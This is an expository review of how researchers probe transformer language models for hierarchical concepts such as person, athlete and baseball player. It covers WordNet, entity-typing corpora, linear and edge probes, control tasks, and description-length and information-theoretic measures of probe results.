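# Probing transformer language models for hierarchical semantic concepts

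## What a concept hierarchy in a language model would be

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts a missing or next piece of text from the text around it. Its training includes no table of categories, but it will still answer that Babe Ruth was a baseball player, an athlete and a person. Researchers who probe language models for hierarchical concepts want to know whether the numbers inside the model encode each of these categories while it processes his name, and whether anything in the model connects the three as a dictionary would. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) uses a taxonomy of persons that puts Babe Ruth under baseball player, baseball player under athlete, and athlete under person. This report uses the same example from here on.

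### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training, and the model's first layer takes this vector as input.

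A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens of the text, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified,

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the token's vector after layer l, aₗ is what attention contributed and fₗ is what the feed-forward network contributed. The vector hₗ is the hidden state of that token at that layer. Keller and Eisenmann illustrate the process with "bat", whose vector may at first have features of both the animal and the sports equipment and may lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier in the text. "Ruth", likewise, starts out as the same vector in a report on the Boston Red Sox and in a sermon on the Book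 of Ruth. Whatever separates the two has to come in through the layers.

Depending on the study, a neuron is a single coordinate of either a hidden state or the wider vector inside a feed-forward layer.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token that might come next. Each vocabulary token has a second vector, the unembedding vector, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with the final hidden state. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Unembedding vectors do not change with context. Phrases that take up several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" and "baseball player", have no unembedding vector, which is one reason Sakata and colleagues work with hidden states instead.

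When a name spans several tokens, researchers must choose which hidden state represents the person. Sakata and colleagues use the one at the name's last token. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), who study single words in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, average over each word's tokens. The hidden state also depends on which surrounding text the model can use. Models of the GPT and Llama families use only the text to the left of a token, while BERT, an older model used in many of the early experiments, fills in masked words using text on both sides. In the phrase "Babe Ruth, the baseball player", the words after "Ruth" can't affect a left-to-right model's hidden state at that token, but BERT's may encode that Ruth is a baseball player only because those words follow his name.

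### Concepts, entity types and WordNet

A concept here is a class of words, mentions or contexts that share a property people can name, such as being an athlete. If every member of one concept also belongs to a broader one, the narrower concept is the child and the broader one is the parent. The is-a relation links child to parent, and linguists call the broader word a hypernym of the narrower one, and the narrower word its hyponym. Entity types, such as person, city and company, are concepts that classify named things.

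Most of the hierarchies in this field come directly or indirectly from WordNet, a lexical database that a group at Princeton University began in 1985. Its unit is the synset, a set of synonyms with one shared meaning. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of "board", which belongs to two synsets, {board, plank} and {board, committee}. Pointers connect the synsets. One synset is a hyponym of another if native speakers accept a sentence of the form "An x is a (kind of) y". The relation is transitive, so in the chain oak, tree, plant, organism, each word falls under all the later ones. It is also asymmetric, since a tree is a kind of plant and therefore a plant is not a kind of tree. The designers also treated hyponymy as inheritance, in which a child has all the features of its parent and at least one more that sets it apart. In 1993 the noun part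 held about 48,800 synsets, in chains that seldom exceeded a dozen levels.

Babe Ruth is a member of the class of baseball players, not a kind of baseball player. Early versions of WordNet didn't mark this difference, and coded "A heroine is a woman" and "Rosa Parks is a woman" in the same way. In *WordNet Nouns* (2006), Miller and Hristea reported checking 24,073 candidate synsets by hand and marking 7,671 of them as instances. Work on language models often follows the older practice and treats the step from Ruth to baseball player as the lowest is-a step of the hierarchy. This is convenient, but that step may pose a different problem for a model than the step from baseball player to athlete. The first requires knowing a fact about one man, while the second requires knowing what two words mean.

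WordNet also gives some concepts more than one parent. Baseball player, for example, is a child of both *athlete, jock* and *participant, player*. Both parents fall under contestant, a level that the taxonomy of Sakata and colleagues does not have. Cao and colleagues point out that the noun hierarchy is a graph in which several paths may join the same two meanings, so the number of steps between them can be ambiguous. Researchers mostly deal with these problems by choosing a definition. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) takes the WordNet graph as its working definition of semantic hierarchy, while Sakata and colleagues use datasets in which every node has one parent. Either choice is reasonable, but a finding that a model "has the hierarchy" then means that it matches one particular hierarchy, and some of the errors in such a study will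 come from debatable choices in that hierarchy.

### The linear probe

The basic instrument for reading a concept from a hidden state is the linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced it for image classifiers, and the formula carries over unchanged:

softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is a hidden state, W is a matrix with one row per label, and b holds one number per label. Each row of W gives a score for its label, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher runs labelled sentences through the model, saves the hidden states at one layer, and adjusts W and b until the probabilities best fit the labels. The model's own weights stay fixed. The result is the probe's accuracy on examples not used in the fitting. For three labels and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, as in Llama 3.1 8B, the probe has 12,291 adjustable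 numbers, compared with about eight billion in the model.

Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. Their probes measure how easily a linear rule can pick up a property, rather than how much information is present. No layer can add information about the input that the layer below it lacked. Yet in ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their probes fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 near the top, because the upper layers had rearranged the information into a form that a simple classifier could separate. In a language model, therefore, a failed probe does not show that a concept is absent. The concept may be encoded in a form that no linear rule can detect, or in another layer.

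Each row of W is also a direction in the space of hidden states, which makes it a candidate concept vector, a vector that represents the concept. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) surveys a closely related method that trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each concept and takes the vector perpendicular to its decision boundary as the concept vector. The survey groups methods by whether they search for concepts in individual neurons or in whole layers. Researchers later also searched for concepts in sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary.

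Softmax makes the probabilities of a probe's labels add up to 1, which is a problem for hierarchies because a parent label and its child can both be correct. A single probe with "baseball player" and "athlete" among its labels would have to split the probability between them for Ruth, who is both. Researchers therefore train either one probe per level of the hierarchy or a yes-or-no probe per concept. In both set-ups, the parent and child have separate classifiers, and the fitting puts no constraint on how the two relate.

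### Four claims

The sentence "the model represents baseball player as a kind of athlete" can make any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. A probe can read the child concept from the hidden state. The evidence would be a probe that recognises baseball players missing from its training data, and that does far worse when the labels are arbitrary (a comparison with the name "control task").
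2. A probe can read the parent concept too. The evidence would be an "athlete" probe that also recognises kinds of athlete which its training data left out.
3. The two readings stand to each other as child and parent. The evidence would be a rule that leads from child to parent but not back, that holds for concepts outside the data used to fit it, and that breaks down when someone shuffles the parents.
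4. The model uses the relation. The evidence would be an intervention, a deliberate change to the hidden state, that alters the child and brings the model's answers about the parent into line.

The first two claims are that a concept is decodable. Researchers easily move from there to claims about how concepts are related, a step that *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) warned against. The paper examined classifiers that took the vectors of two words and decided whether one was a hypernym of the other. The classifiers had learned which words are typical hypernyms, not the relation between the two words. Such a classifier accepts "dog, animal" because "animal" is usually the broader term in a pair, and it would accept "oak, animal" for the same reason.

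There are similar grounds for caution with BERT. Cao and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Ravichander and others that used 576 word pairs from WordNet. The probe's accuracy was above 0.90 when it had seen the narrower word in training but not the broader one, and below 0.60, close to chance, when it had seen neither. Its high accuracy apparently came mostly from having seen one of the words before.

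A test of the relation also has to be sensitive to direction. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) points out that cosine similarity, the most common measure of closeness between vectors, is the same whichever word comes first. A high similarity between "athlete" and "baseball player" therefore doesn't show which is the parent, or whether they are siblings. When the study reversed its word pairs and swapped the labels to match, the models handled hypernymy better than hyponymy, which is unexpected if the two are the same relation read in opposite directions.

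Cao and colleagues designed their test to address these difficulties. Their probe scores a pair of words by the product eᵥᵀWᵣeᵤ, where eᵥ and eᵤ are the words' vectors and Wᵣ is a learned matrix for relation r, so swapping the words can change the score. They excluded every test word, in all its inflected forms, from training. For transitivity, they trained on direct pairs only, such as robin and bird or bird and animal, and tested on indirect ones such as robin and animal. Earlier studies had trained on both kinds, so the probe could learn transitivity from the training data. Under these stricter conditions, the asymmetric relations, including is-a, still occupied fairly distinct regions of the space, but their defining properties showed up only moderately well. These results are some evidence for a directed relation but fall well short of showing a clean taxonomy.

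None of this shows whether the model uses the information. A probe is a separate classifier, fitted after the model has been trained. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) stresses that a probe's success shows a correlation between hidden states and labels, not that the model uses the property to make predictions. In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding gave three criteria for representation, one of which is that the system must use the information to perform a given task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying the criterion to a task makes the conclusion less general. This matters in practice because a model might use "athlete" when it answers a question about Ruth's career and ignore it when it picks a pronoun.

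Showing that a model uses a hierarchical relation also takes more than showing that it uses the two concepts. Suppose an intervention changes Ruth from a baseball player to a physicist, and the model answers "physicist" when asked for his profession. The model has used the child concept, but if it still calls him an athlete, it has not used the link from child to parent. A model that used the link would switch to "scientist" and leave "person" unchanged. Sakata and colleagues therefore distinguish this test from simple steering. They also report models in which a linear method recovers the parent well, but pushing along the same directions barely changes the output.

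### Why the parent comes almost free

Concepts in a hierarchy differ from most properties that researchers probe for, such as tense or part of speech, because some of them contain others. Every correct "baseball player" label implies a correct "athlete" label, so anyone who can read the narrower concept from a model can look up the broader one without further information from the model.

A report that broad concepts are easier to decode than narrow ones is weak evidence of hierarchy. In an invented example, a probe names the right sport for 70 of 100 athletes, the wrong sport for 25, and labels the remaining 5 as musicians. Replacing each answer with its parent class gives "athlete" for 95 of the 100. The score rises because confusing one sport with another no longer counts as an error, and it would rise just as much if the model had no general concept of an athlete.

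Even a linear probe for "athlete" can be just a list of sports. Suppose one vector has an inner product near 1 with the hidden states of baseball players and near 0 with all others, a second vector does the same for golfers, a third for boxers, and so on through the sports. The sum of these vectors then has an inner product near 1 with every athlete and near 0 with everyone else, so it works as a linear probe for "athlete". A detector for "person" could be a longer list, with physicists and film actors added.

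WordNet's principle of inheritance suggests that a real parent concept would be a component shared by the hidden states of all athletes, to which each sport adds its own. Leaving one branch out of training tests whether a probe has found such a component or only learned a list of sports. If the "athlete" probe is trained without golfers, it should still recognize them if it detects a shared component, but miss them if it has only learned a list. The difference is less clear in practice, because golfers appear in much the same sentences as tennis players, so a loose detector for tennis will also pick up some golfers. Recognizing the missing branch is therefore stronger evidence of a shared component when that branch is less similar to the ones in training.

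Psychologists faced this problem when studying people. In 1969 Collins and Quillian found that subjects confirmed "A canary can sing" faster than "A canary can fly", and were slower still with "A canary has skin". They concluded that the mind stores flight with birds and skin with animals, and has to move up the hierarchy to retrieve these facts. But subjects also confirm "A robin is a bird" faster than "An ostrich is a bird", although both are one step below "bird" in the hierarchy. When Miller and colleagues described WordNet, most psychologists accepted that people arrange nouns in a hierarchy, but they still disagreed on whether general facts are stored once, with the parent concept, or again with every child.

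## Corpora of entity types and the first probes, 2012 to 2020

Training a probe for a concept requires labelled examples of it. For names such as Babe Ruth, the labels came from named entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and sorting them by type. *Fine-Grained Entity Recognition* (Ling and Weld, 2012) lists several early label sets, all of them short. MUC-7, an evaluation from the 1990s, had person, location and organization. The CoNLL task of 2003 added miscellaneous, and OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus, had 18 types. In all of these, Ruth's only type is person, so they can't be used to compare a child concept with its parent.

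### From a list of types to a tree

Ling and Weld built a finer set of types from Freebase, a collaborative knowledge base whose contributors had assigned types to its entries. They dropped types with very few entries and merged some narrow ones (the Olympic Games and the football World Cup both became "sports event"), which left 112. They let an entity have several types because fine types overlap; Monopoly, for instance, is both a game and a product. Researchers call the label set and its data FIGER, after the system Ling and Weld trained on the data.

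*Context-Dependent Fine-Grained Entity Type Tagging* (Gillick, Lazic and colleagues, 2014) turned the flat list of 112 types into a tree of about 90. The top level contains person, location, organization and other, with up to two levels below them, as in person, artist, actor. Each label implies the labels above it. The tree has "athlete" under "person" but nothing under "athlete", so it covers two steps of Ruth's path but not "baseball player".

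Choi, Levy and colleagues (2018) dropped the fixed tree in *Ultra-Fine Entity Typing*. They showed crowd workers a sentence and asked them to label an entity in it with at least one general and two specific types from a vocabulary of about 10,000 common noun phrases. In one sentence, the tennis player Bruguera says he grew tired during a match, and the labels for "he" are person, athlete, player, adult, male and contestant. The types are grouped as general, fine or ultra-fine, but types in one group are not linked to their parents in another.

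*Few-NERD* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2021) returned to a small tree of entity types. It tests how well a system learns a new type from a few labelled examples, and one of its standard splits keeps whole branches of the tree out of training. Because the benchmark supplies examples of each new type, it does not test whether an existing "person" classifier already covers a new kind of person.

| Corpus | Types | Structure | Labelled by hand | Method of hand labelling |
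|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIGER (Ling and Weld) | 112 | list | 562 entities in 434 sentences | full annotation of 18 news reports |
| Fine-grained OntoNotes (Gillick and colleagues) | about 90 | tree, 3 levels | 12,017 mentions in 77 news documents | six annotators, with a label kept if two chose it |
| Ultra-Fine (Choi and colleagues) | 10,331 | 3 bins, no tree | about 6,000 mentions | five crowd workers proposed types and five others checked them |
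| Few-NERD (Ding and colleagues) | 66 under 8 | tree, 2 levels | 491,700 entities in 188,238 sentences | two annotators per paragraph, then an expert |

### Labels copied from a knowledge base

Few-NERD took 70 annotators an average of 32 hours each, or about 2,240 hours in total, not counting the experts' time. Ling and Weld labelled only their test data by hand and used distant supervision to make their training data. When a name in a Wikipedia sentence links to an article, a program follows the link, finds the matching entry in Freebase and copies the entry's types onto the name. Ling and Weld trained on two million sentences labelled this way.

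The copied types describe the entity, regardless of what the sentence says about it. Gillick and colleagues give the example of Clint Eastwood, who has 30 labels in the knowledge base YAGO, including actor, mayor, composer and defender. A given news story will support only a few of them. Ruth also appeared in films, so if a knowledge base lists him as an actor, sentences about his home runs will get that label too. When Gillick and colleagues compared Freebase's labels with those of their annotators, the copied labels included 80% of the human ones, but only half of the copied labels were correct in context.

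Some errors come from the link or from the knowledge base. *Learning to Denoise Distantly-Labeled Data for Entity Typing* (2019) describes a person named Gascoyne who received the label "region" because Gascoyne is also a region of Western Australia. Ling and Weld noticed that Freebase gave the United States the types "language" and "cemetery".

Missing labels are a particular problem in a hierarchy, where a specific label implies more general ones. Choi and colleagues added a source of labels that depends on context, the main noun of the phrase, so that "the incumbent chairman of the African Union" gets the label "chairman". In a sample of 100 such examples, the labels were about 80% correct, compared with 78% for labels copied from a knowledge base. But the phrase doesn't supply the label "person", so ordinary training would count "person" as a wrong answer for this chairman. Choi and colleagues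 therefore computed the training error separately for each of their three bins and, for each example, skipped any bin that had no label.

Gillick and colleagues cleaned their copied labels with three rules. If an entity had two sibling types, they kept only the parent. They also removed types that conflicted with the output of a coarse four-way classifier, and types that occurred only once in a document. Together the rules raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of the classifier trained on these labels from 62.0 to 70.0. However, the sibling rule also removes correct labels. Barack Obama is both a politician and an author in Freebase, so the rule keeps only his "person" label, and the classifier has to learn about politicians from mayors and governors.

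The choice between copied and contextual labels also changes what a probe tests. If a probe predicts "mayor" from the hidden state of Eastwood's name in a film review, the prediction is correct by the copied labels and wrong by the contextual ones. Copied labels are therefore suited to testing what a model encodes about Eastwood in general, and contextual labels to testing what it encodes about him in that sentence.

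### Scoring a path

Suppose the correct labels for Ruth are person, athlete and baseball player, and a classifier predicts person, athlete and tennis player. Strict accuracy is 0 because the two sets do not match exactly. Precision, the share of predicted labels that are correct, is 2/3. Recall, the share of correct labels that the classifier predicted, is also 2/3, and so is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If the classifier had predicted person, scientist and physicist, strict accuracy would still be 0, but the other three measures would fall to 1/3.

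They also reward classifiers for leaving out specific types they might get wrong. A classifier that stops at "athlete" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8. It scores higher than the classifier that named the wrong sport, although neither identified the right one.

Ling and Weld defined two ways of combining such scores over many entities. "Loose macro" averages the scores over entities, while "loose micro" pools all the labels, so longer paths weigh more. If the test also contains someone whose only label is "person", and the classifier gets it right, macro precision is the average of 2/3 and 1, or 5/6. Micro precision is three correct labels out of four, or 3/4.

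In both cases the top of the tree can hide the rest. In fine-grained OntoNotes, 11,909 of the 17,704 labels are at the top level. A classifier that got all of these right and never predicted anything narrower would have a precision of 1, a recall of 0.67 and a pooled F1 of about 0.80. That is better than the 0.70 which Gillick and colleagues reached with their best classifier, and it would say nothing about any child concept. Their results by level are much more informative:

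| | Top level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | person | artist | actor |
| Labels in the corpus | 11,909 | 5,209 | 586 |
| F1 of the best classifier | 82.8 | 40.0 | 12.3 |
| Average F1 of one annotator against the consensus | 96 | 83 | 78 |

Choi and colleagues found a similar decline, from 61.0 for general types to 39.4 for fine and 14.6 for ultra-fine ones. Part of such a decline comes from the labels, because annotators also agree less at the deeper levels. The 78 is if anything too high, since each annotator's own labels count towards the consensus. Deeper types also have fewer training examples. So if a probe does worse on "actor" than on "person", that is weak evidence that the model encodes "actor" less clearly.

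FIGER's evaluation had this weakness. Ling and Weld compared FIGER with a standard recognizer that had only four types, and the strict scores were close, at 0.471 for FIGER and 0.425 for the recognizer. They attributed the small gap to the test data, in which 217 of the 562 entities were people and the text gave no narrower type for them.

### Sharing parameters between parent and child

In most of these classifiers each label had its own weights, so a rare child type gained nothing from the many examples of its parent. Shimaoka, Stenetorp and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Architectures for Fine-grained Entity Type Classification*, built the tree into the weights. Their classifier gives each label a weight vector, and these vectors form the columns of a matrix that is the product of two others:

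Wᵀ = VS

V contains learned vectors, one for each node of the tree. S is fixed and contains only zeros and ones. The column of S for a given label has a 1 for the label itself and for each of its ancestors. For Ruth's path the columns would begin (1, 0, 0) for person, (1, 1, 0) for athlete and (1, 1, 1) for baseball player, so the weights come to

w(person) = v₁
w(athlete) = v₁ + v₂
w(baseball player) = v₁ + v₂ + v₃

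Every example of a baseball player now also adjusts v₁ and v₂, which all other athletes share. Addition thus implements WordNet's principle of inheritance.

On fine-grained OntoNotes, the encoding brought modest gains to three networks that also used hand-designed features, raising their micro F1 from 64.2 to 64.9, from 62.9 to 64.6 and from 63.6 to 64.9. Without those features the changes were 0.2 points or less, and one was negative. On FIGER the effect was inconsistent. Shimaoka and colleagues attribute the difference to the better-formed taxonomy of OntoNotes, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately. Training data mattered far more. A classifier with features much like those of Gillick and colleagues scored 9.85 points lower when trained on public data instead of Google's own news collection.

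Shimaoka and colleagues also plotted the label vectors and found that the encoding produced clear clusters, one for each branch of the tree. The formula makes such clusters likely because all labels under "person" contain v₁. The clusters therefore reflect the classifier's design and are not evidence that the text, or a language model, has the same structure.

The encoding doesn't guarantee consistent answers either. The classifier computes a separate probability for each label, and if v₂ has a positive inner product with the input, "athlete" gets a higher probability than "person". Gillick and colleagues had dealt with this at the prediction stage by multiplying each label's probability by that of its parent. This prevents a child from being more probable than its parent, and it raised F1 from 68.4 to 69.8.

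### Edge probing

The systems described so far learned to label text, and their scores measure the whole system. By 2019 researchers had models such as BERT, trained on raw text without entity labels, and could test whether entity types were already readable from their vectors. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) turned eight standard annotation tasks into probes of the same design. They called the method edge probing because it treats each annotation as a labelled edge of a graph attached to one or two spans of text.

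For entities, the probe receives the model's vectors for one span, such as "Disney" in "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", and has to predict its type, here "organization". It combines these vectors into one with a learned weighted average and passes the result through a small two-layer network, which makes it somewhat more powerful than a linear probe. The probe gets no vectors from outside the span, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in the vectors for "Disney".

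A probe could still score high from the name alone, since "Boston" usually refers to a place. Tenney and colleagues therefore trained the same probe on each model's token vectors before any context is added. On entity types, this lexical baseline reached an F1 of 91.8 for BERT-large, and the full model reached 96.5. For the original GPT, the scores were 88.6 and 92.9. Context thus removed more than half of BERT-large's remaining errors, but the probe reached most of its score without it. By comparison, when the probe had to label phrases as noun phrases, verb phrases and so on, context raised BERT-large's score from 69.0 to 87.0.

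Tenney and colleagues also ran two baselines with ELMo, an earlier model built from recurrent networks. In the first, they replaced all weights above the word level with random ones. The probe still did better than the lexical baseline, but training accounted for a little over 70% of ELMo's gain from context. In the second, they gave the probe the context-free vectors of one neighbouring word on each side, which closed 72% of the gap between the lexical baseline and full ELMo. Both figures are averages over all the tasks, so they don't show how much of the gain for entity types came from nearby words.

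Edge probing gives good evidence that coarse entity types can be decoded from BERT. It does not test for hierarchy, because the entity labels came from OntoNotes, in which no type is the parent of another.

### Entity types in current decoder models

Left-to-right models, also called decoders, have largely replaced BERT. Shachar, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *NER Retriever*, looked for fine entity types in several of them, including Llama 3.1 8B. They took 20 fine types from Few-NERD, with 20 sentences for each, and saved the vectors at the last token of each name. They then checked whether pairs of mentions of the same type had higher cosine similarity than pairs of different types. They trained no probe, so a good result can't come from a probe's training. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a random pair of the same type is more similar than a random pair of different types. Guessing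 would give 0.5.

The best AUC across 416 places in Llama was 0.78, in the value vectors of the 17th of 32 layers. Attention passes value vectors from one token to others, and the model computes them by rescaling the hidden state and multiplying it by a learned matrix. The type information was therefore also in the hidden state, but the matrix brings it out more clearly. The best AUCs for Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 were only 0.60 and 0.56. These models may still represent entity types, because cosine similarity weighs all of a vector's coordinates together, and a trained probe might find a direction that separates the types well.

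Shachar and colleagues then used the vectors to search for all texts that mention an entity of a given type. The value vectors from layer 17 did about twice as well as the model's final output. Performance doubled again after they trained a small network on 400 types from another corpus to bring mentions close to the name of their type. In a two-dimensional plot of the trained network's output, politicians, artists and actors are close together, as are mountains, roads and bodies of water. This resembles a hierarchy, but it appears after training with type labels, and reducing 500 dimensions to two can distort distances.

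A classification probe is also more accurate before the last layer. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) includes a DBpedia task, in which the probe classifies encyclopedia entries by the kind of thing they describe. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, accuracy was 93.3% at 60% of its depth and 91.3% at the final layer. The smaller Llama 3 models showed the same pattern.

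The identity of an entity may be readable in earlier layers than its type. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025), linear probes identified which entity a mention referred to with an F1 of about 0.9, peaking around layers 6 to 8 of Llama-2 7B. The comparison with Shachar and colleagues is loose because the models and measures differ. If identity is this easy to read, an "athlete" probe could be a list of individual athletes instead of a list of sports.

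*Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) examined the answer a model is about to give, rather than a name it has read. In Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, the general class of the answer formed in lower layers than the answer itself. For a question about a book's original language, "language" would become likely before "Dutch". This order is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the model derives the answer from its class.

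### Errors that come from the taxonomy

In fine-grained OntoNotes, more than half of the mentions that Choi and colleagues examined had only the label "other". Their best classifier reached an F1 of 94 on this label and 58 on the real types. Mentions labeled "other" share only the lack of a better place in the tree, so the label is not a meaningful concept, and a probe's success on it should not count as evidence that a model represents one.

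Taxonomies also divide the same entities differently. For Few-NERD, Ding and colleagues merged countries, provinces and cities into one type because annotators had trouble telling them apart from context, while Gillick and colleagues kept city and country separate. A model might therefore distinguish cities from countries without scoring any higher on Few-NERD. Ding and colleagues also added the type "scholar" because their trial annotations contained many mathematicians, physicists and other researchers, for whom the FIGER scheme had no type.

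Concepts with several parents fit badly into a tree. Gillick and colleagues preferred a taxonomy that would give each mention a single path, which meant repeating some labels. "Music" appears in their tree under artist, organization and art, for musicians, bands and works respectively. A probe for "music" that ignored the path would have to cover all three. Gillick and colleagues decided against using YAGO's labels directly, partly because its types can have several parents and partly because it has odd classes such as "good person".

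WordNet causes similar problems. Its class "contestant" is correct for Ruth, but hardly anyone describes him that way. The same word appeared among the labels for the tennis player Bruguera, probably because Choi and colleagues had used WordNet to add broader terms to the crowd workers' answers. If a "contestant" probe fails on baseball players, the reason may be that writers seldom use that word for them. WordNet also has two paths upward from "baseball player", one through "athlete" and one through "player", which can distort the scores. If the correct path is person, contestant, athlete, baseball player and the prediction goes through "player" instead, strict accuracy is 0 and F1 is 3/4, although every predicted label is true of Ruth.

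*ExpertLens* (2025) used hand-made lists covering ten domains of four concepts each, such as cat, dog, cheetah and horse under "animal". It avoided WordNet because WordNet's hierarchical relations are often unintuitive. Such lists are easy to defend, but they have only two levels and contain the clearest cases, so good results on them may not hold for a full taxonomy.

The choice of classes matters even when every class is sound. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) intervened on class representations in two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The results differed strongly between classes, and the ranking of the classes was stable across the two models. A study that reports only an average over classes can therefore look better or worse simply because of which classes its taxonomy includes. After the first probes, researchers tried to avoid ready-made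 taxonomies by naming clusters of hidden states, as in BERT ConceptNet, or by having language models write the labels.

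## What probe accuracy does and does not show, from 2019

A probe is itself a trained classifier, so its accuracy may reflect its own training as much as what the model encodes. If the hidden state at "Ruth" still identifies the name, a flexible probe can memorize a label for every name in its training data and predict "athlete" for Ruth whether or not the model encodes anything about sport. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) looked for a way to distinguish this memorization from information encoded by the model. They compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials, whereas Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers.

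### Control tasks and selectivity

Their method gives the probe a second task that the model can't have learned anything about. For part-of-speech tagging, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. They matched the frequencies of the real tags, so guessing common tags worked about equally well in both tasks. A probe can solve this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

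The results below come from the first contextual layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags, and it was far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and removed much of its capacity to memorise. Dropout, a popular way to limit probes by switching off random units during training, did not help here. Linear probes can memorise too, since this one got 71.2% of the meaningless labels right.

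Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses a word's identity to guess its tag.

For entity types, the same control would assign each name a random type and keep it wherever the name occurs, so Ruth might always be a river and Boston an actor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes. They are of limited use for hierarchies. An "athlete" probe might recognise a few separate sports without having found anything that athletes share. It would still appear selective, because it would do much worse on the control, which requires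 memorising thousands of names.

### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 0.5 takes one bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes about 0.014.

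Bob also needs the probe, and a complicated probe is expensive to send. One solution, the online code, lets him train it himself. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without any probe. Both then train the same probe on these labels and use it to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total cost is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1)

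where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The code is short if the probe finds the rule after a few examples. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which charges for the probe's weights directly, and the two methods agreed.

One test used ELMo's word vectors before any context is added, with a probe of two hidden layers. The probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the arbitrary ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the online code took only 173 kilobits for the real tags, compared with 302 for the arbitrary ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

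They also measured the 18 entity types of OntoNotes. Without a probe, encoding each of the 128,738 training labels would take about 4.2 bits, or roughly 525 kilobits in all.

| Vectors given to the probe | Accuracy | Online code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, no context | 92.3 | 40 |
| First contextual layer, random weights | 93.5 | 35 |
| First contextual layer, trained | 95.0 | 27 |

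Context from a trained layer saved 13 kilobits, compared with 5 for a random one. But the word vectors alone had already removed most of the bits, which fits the high lexical baseline Tenney and colleagues reported for entity types.

### Information that was already in the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole search for modest probes. If probing is meant to find out how much information hidden states contain about a label, the natural measure is mutual information:

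I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

T is the label, R is the hidden state, and H is the uncertainty in bits. H(T | R) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the hidden state is known. A probe's average cross-entropy loss per label can't be lower than this, so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the hidden state carries about the label. Stronger probes give tighter bounds, so researchers should use the strongest one they can train. On this view, the question of whether the hidden states encode a property or the probe has learned it poses a false choice.

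The same mathematics implies, under one assumption, that BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about entity types as the text itself. BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence S, and no computation can add information about the labels T, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R), where R now stands for all the hidden states of the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never produces exactly the same vector for two different contexts. Someone could then in principle reconstruct the sentence from the vectors, so I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S). The two quantities must therefore be equal, which means that a perfect probe would measure a property of English and reveal nothing about BERT.

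Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. BERT did better on part of speech in only five of eleven languages. It did better on grammatical relations in all eleven, but by at most about 12% of the labels' total uncertainty. Some of the part-of-speech differences were negative, which the theory rules out for perfect probes, so even strong probes failed to extract everything the vectors contain.

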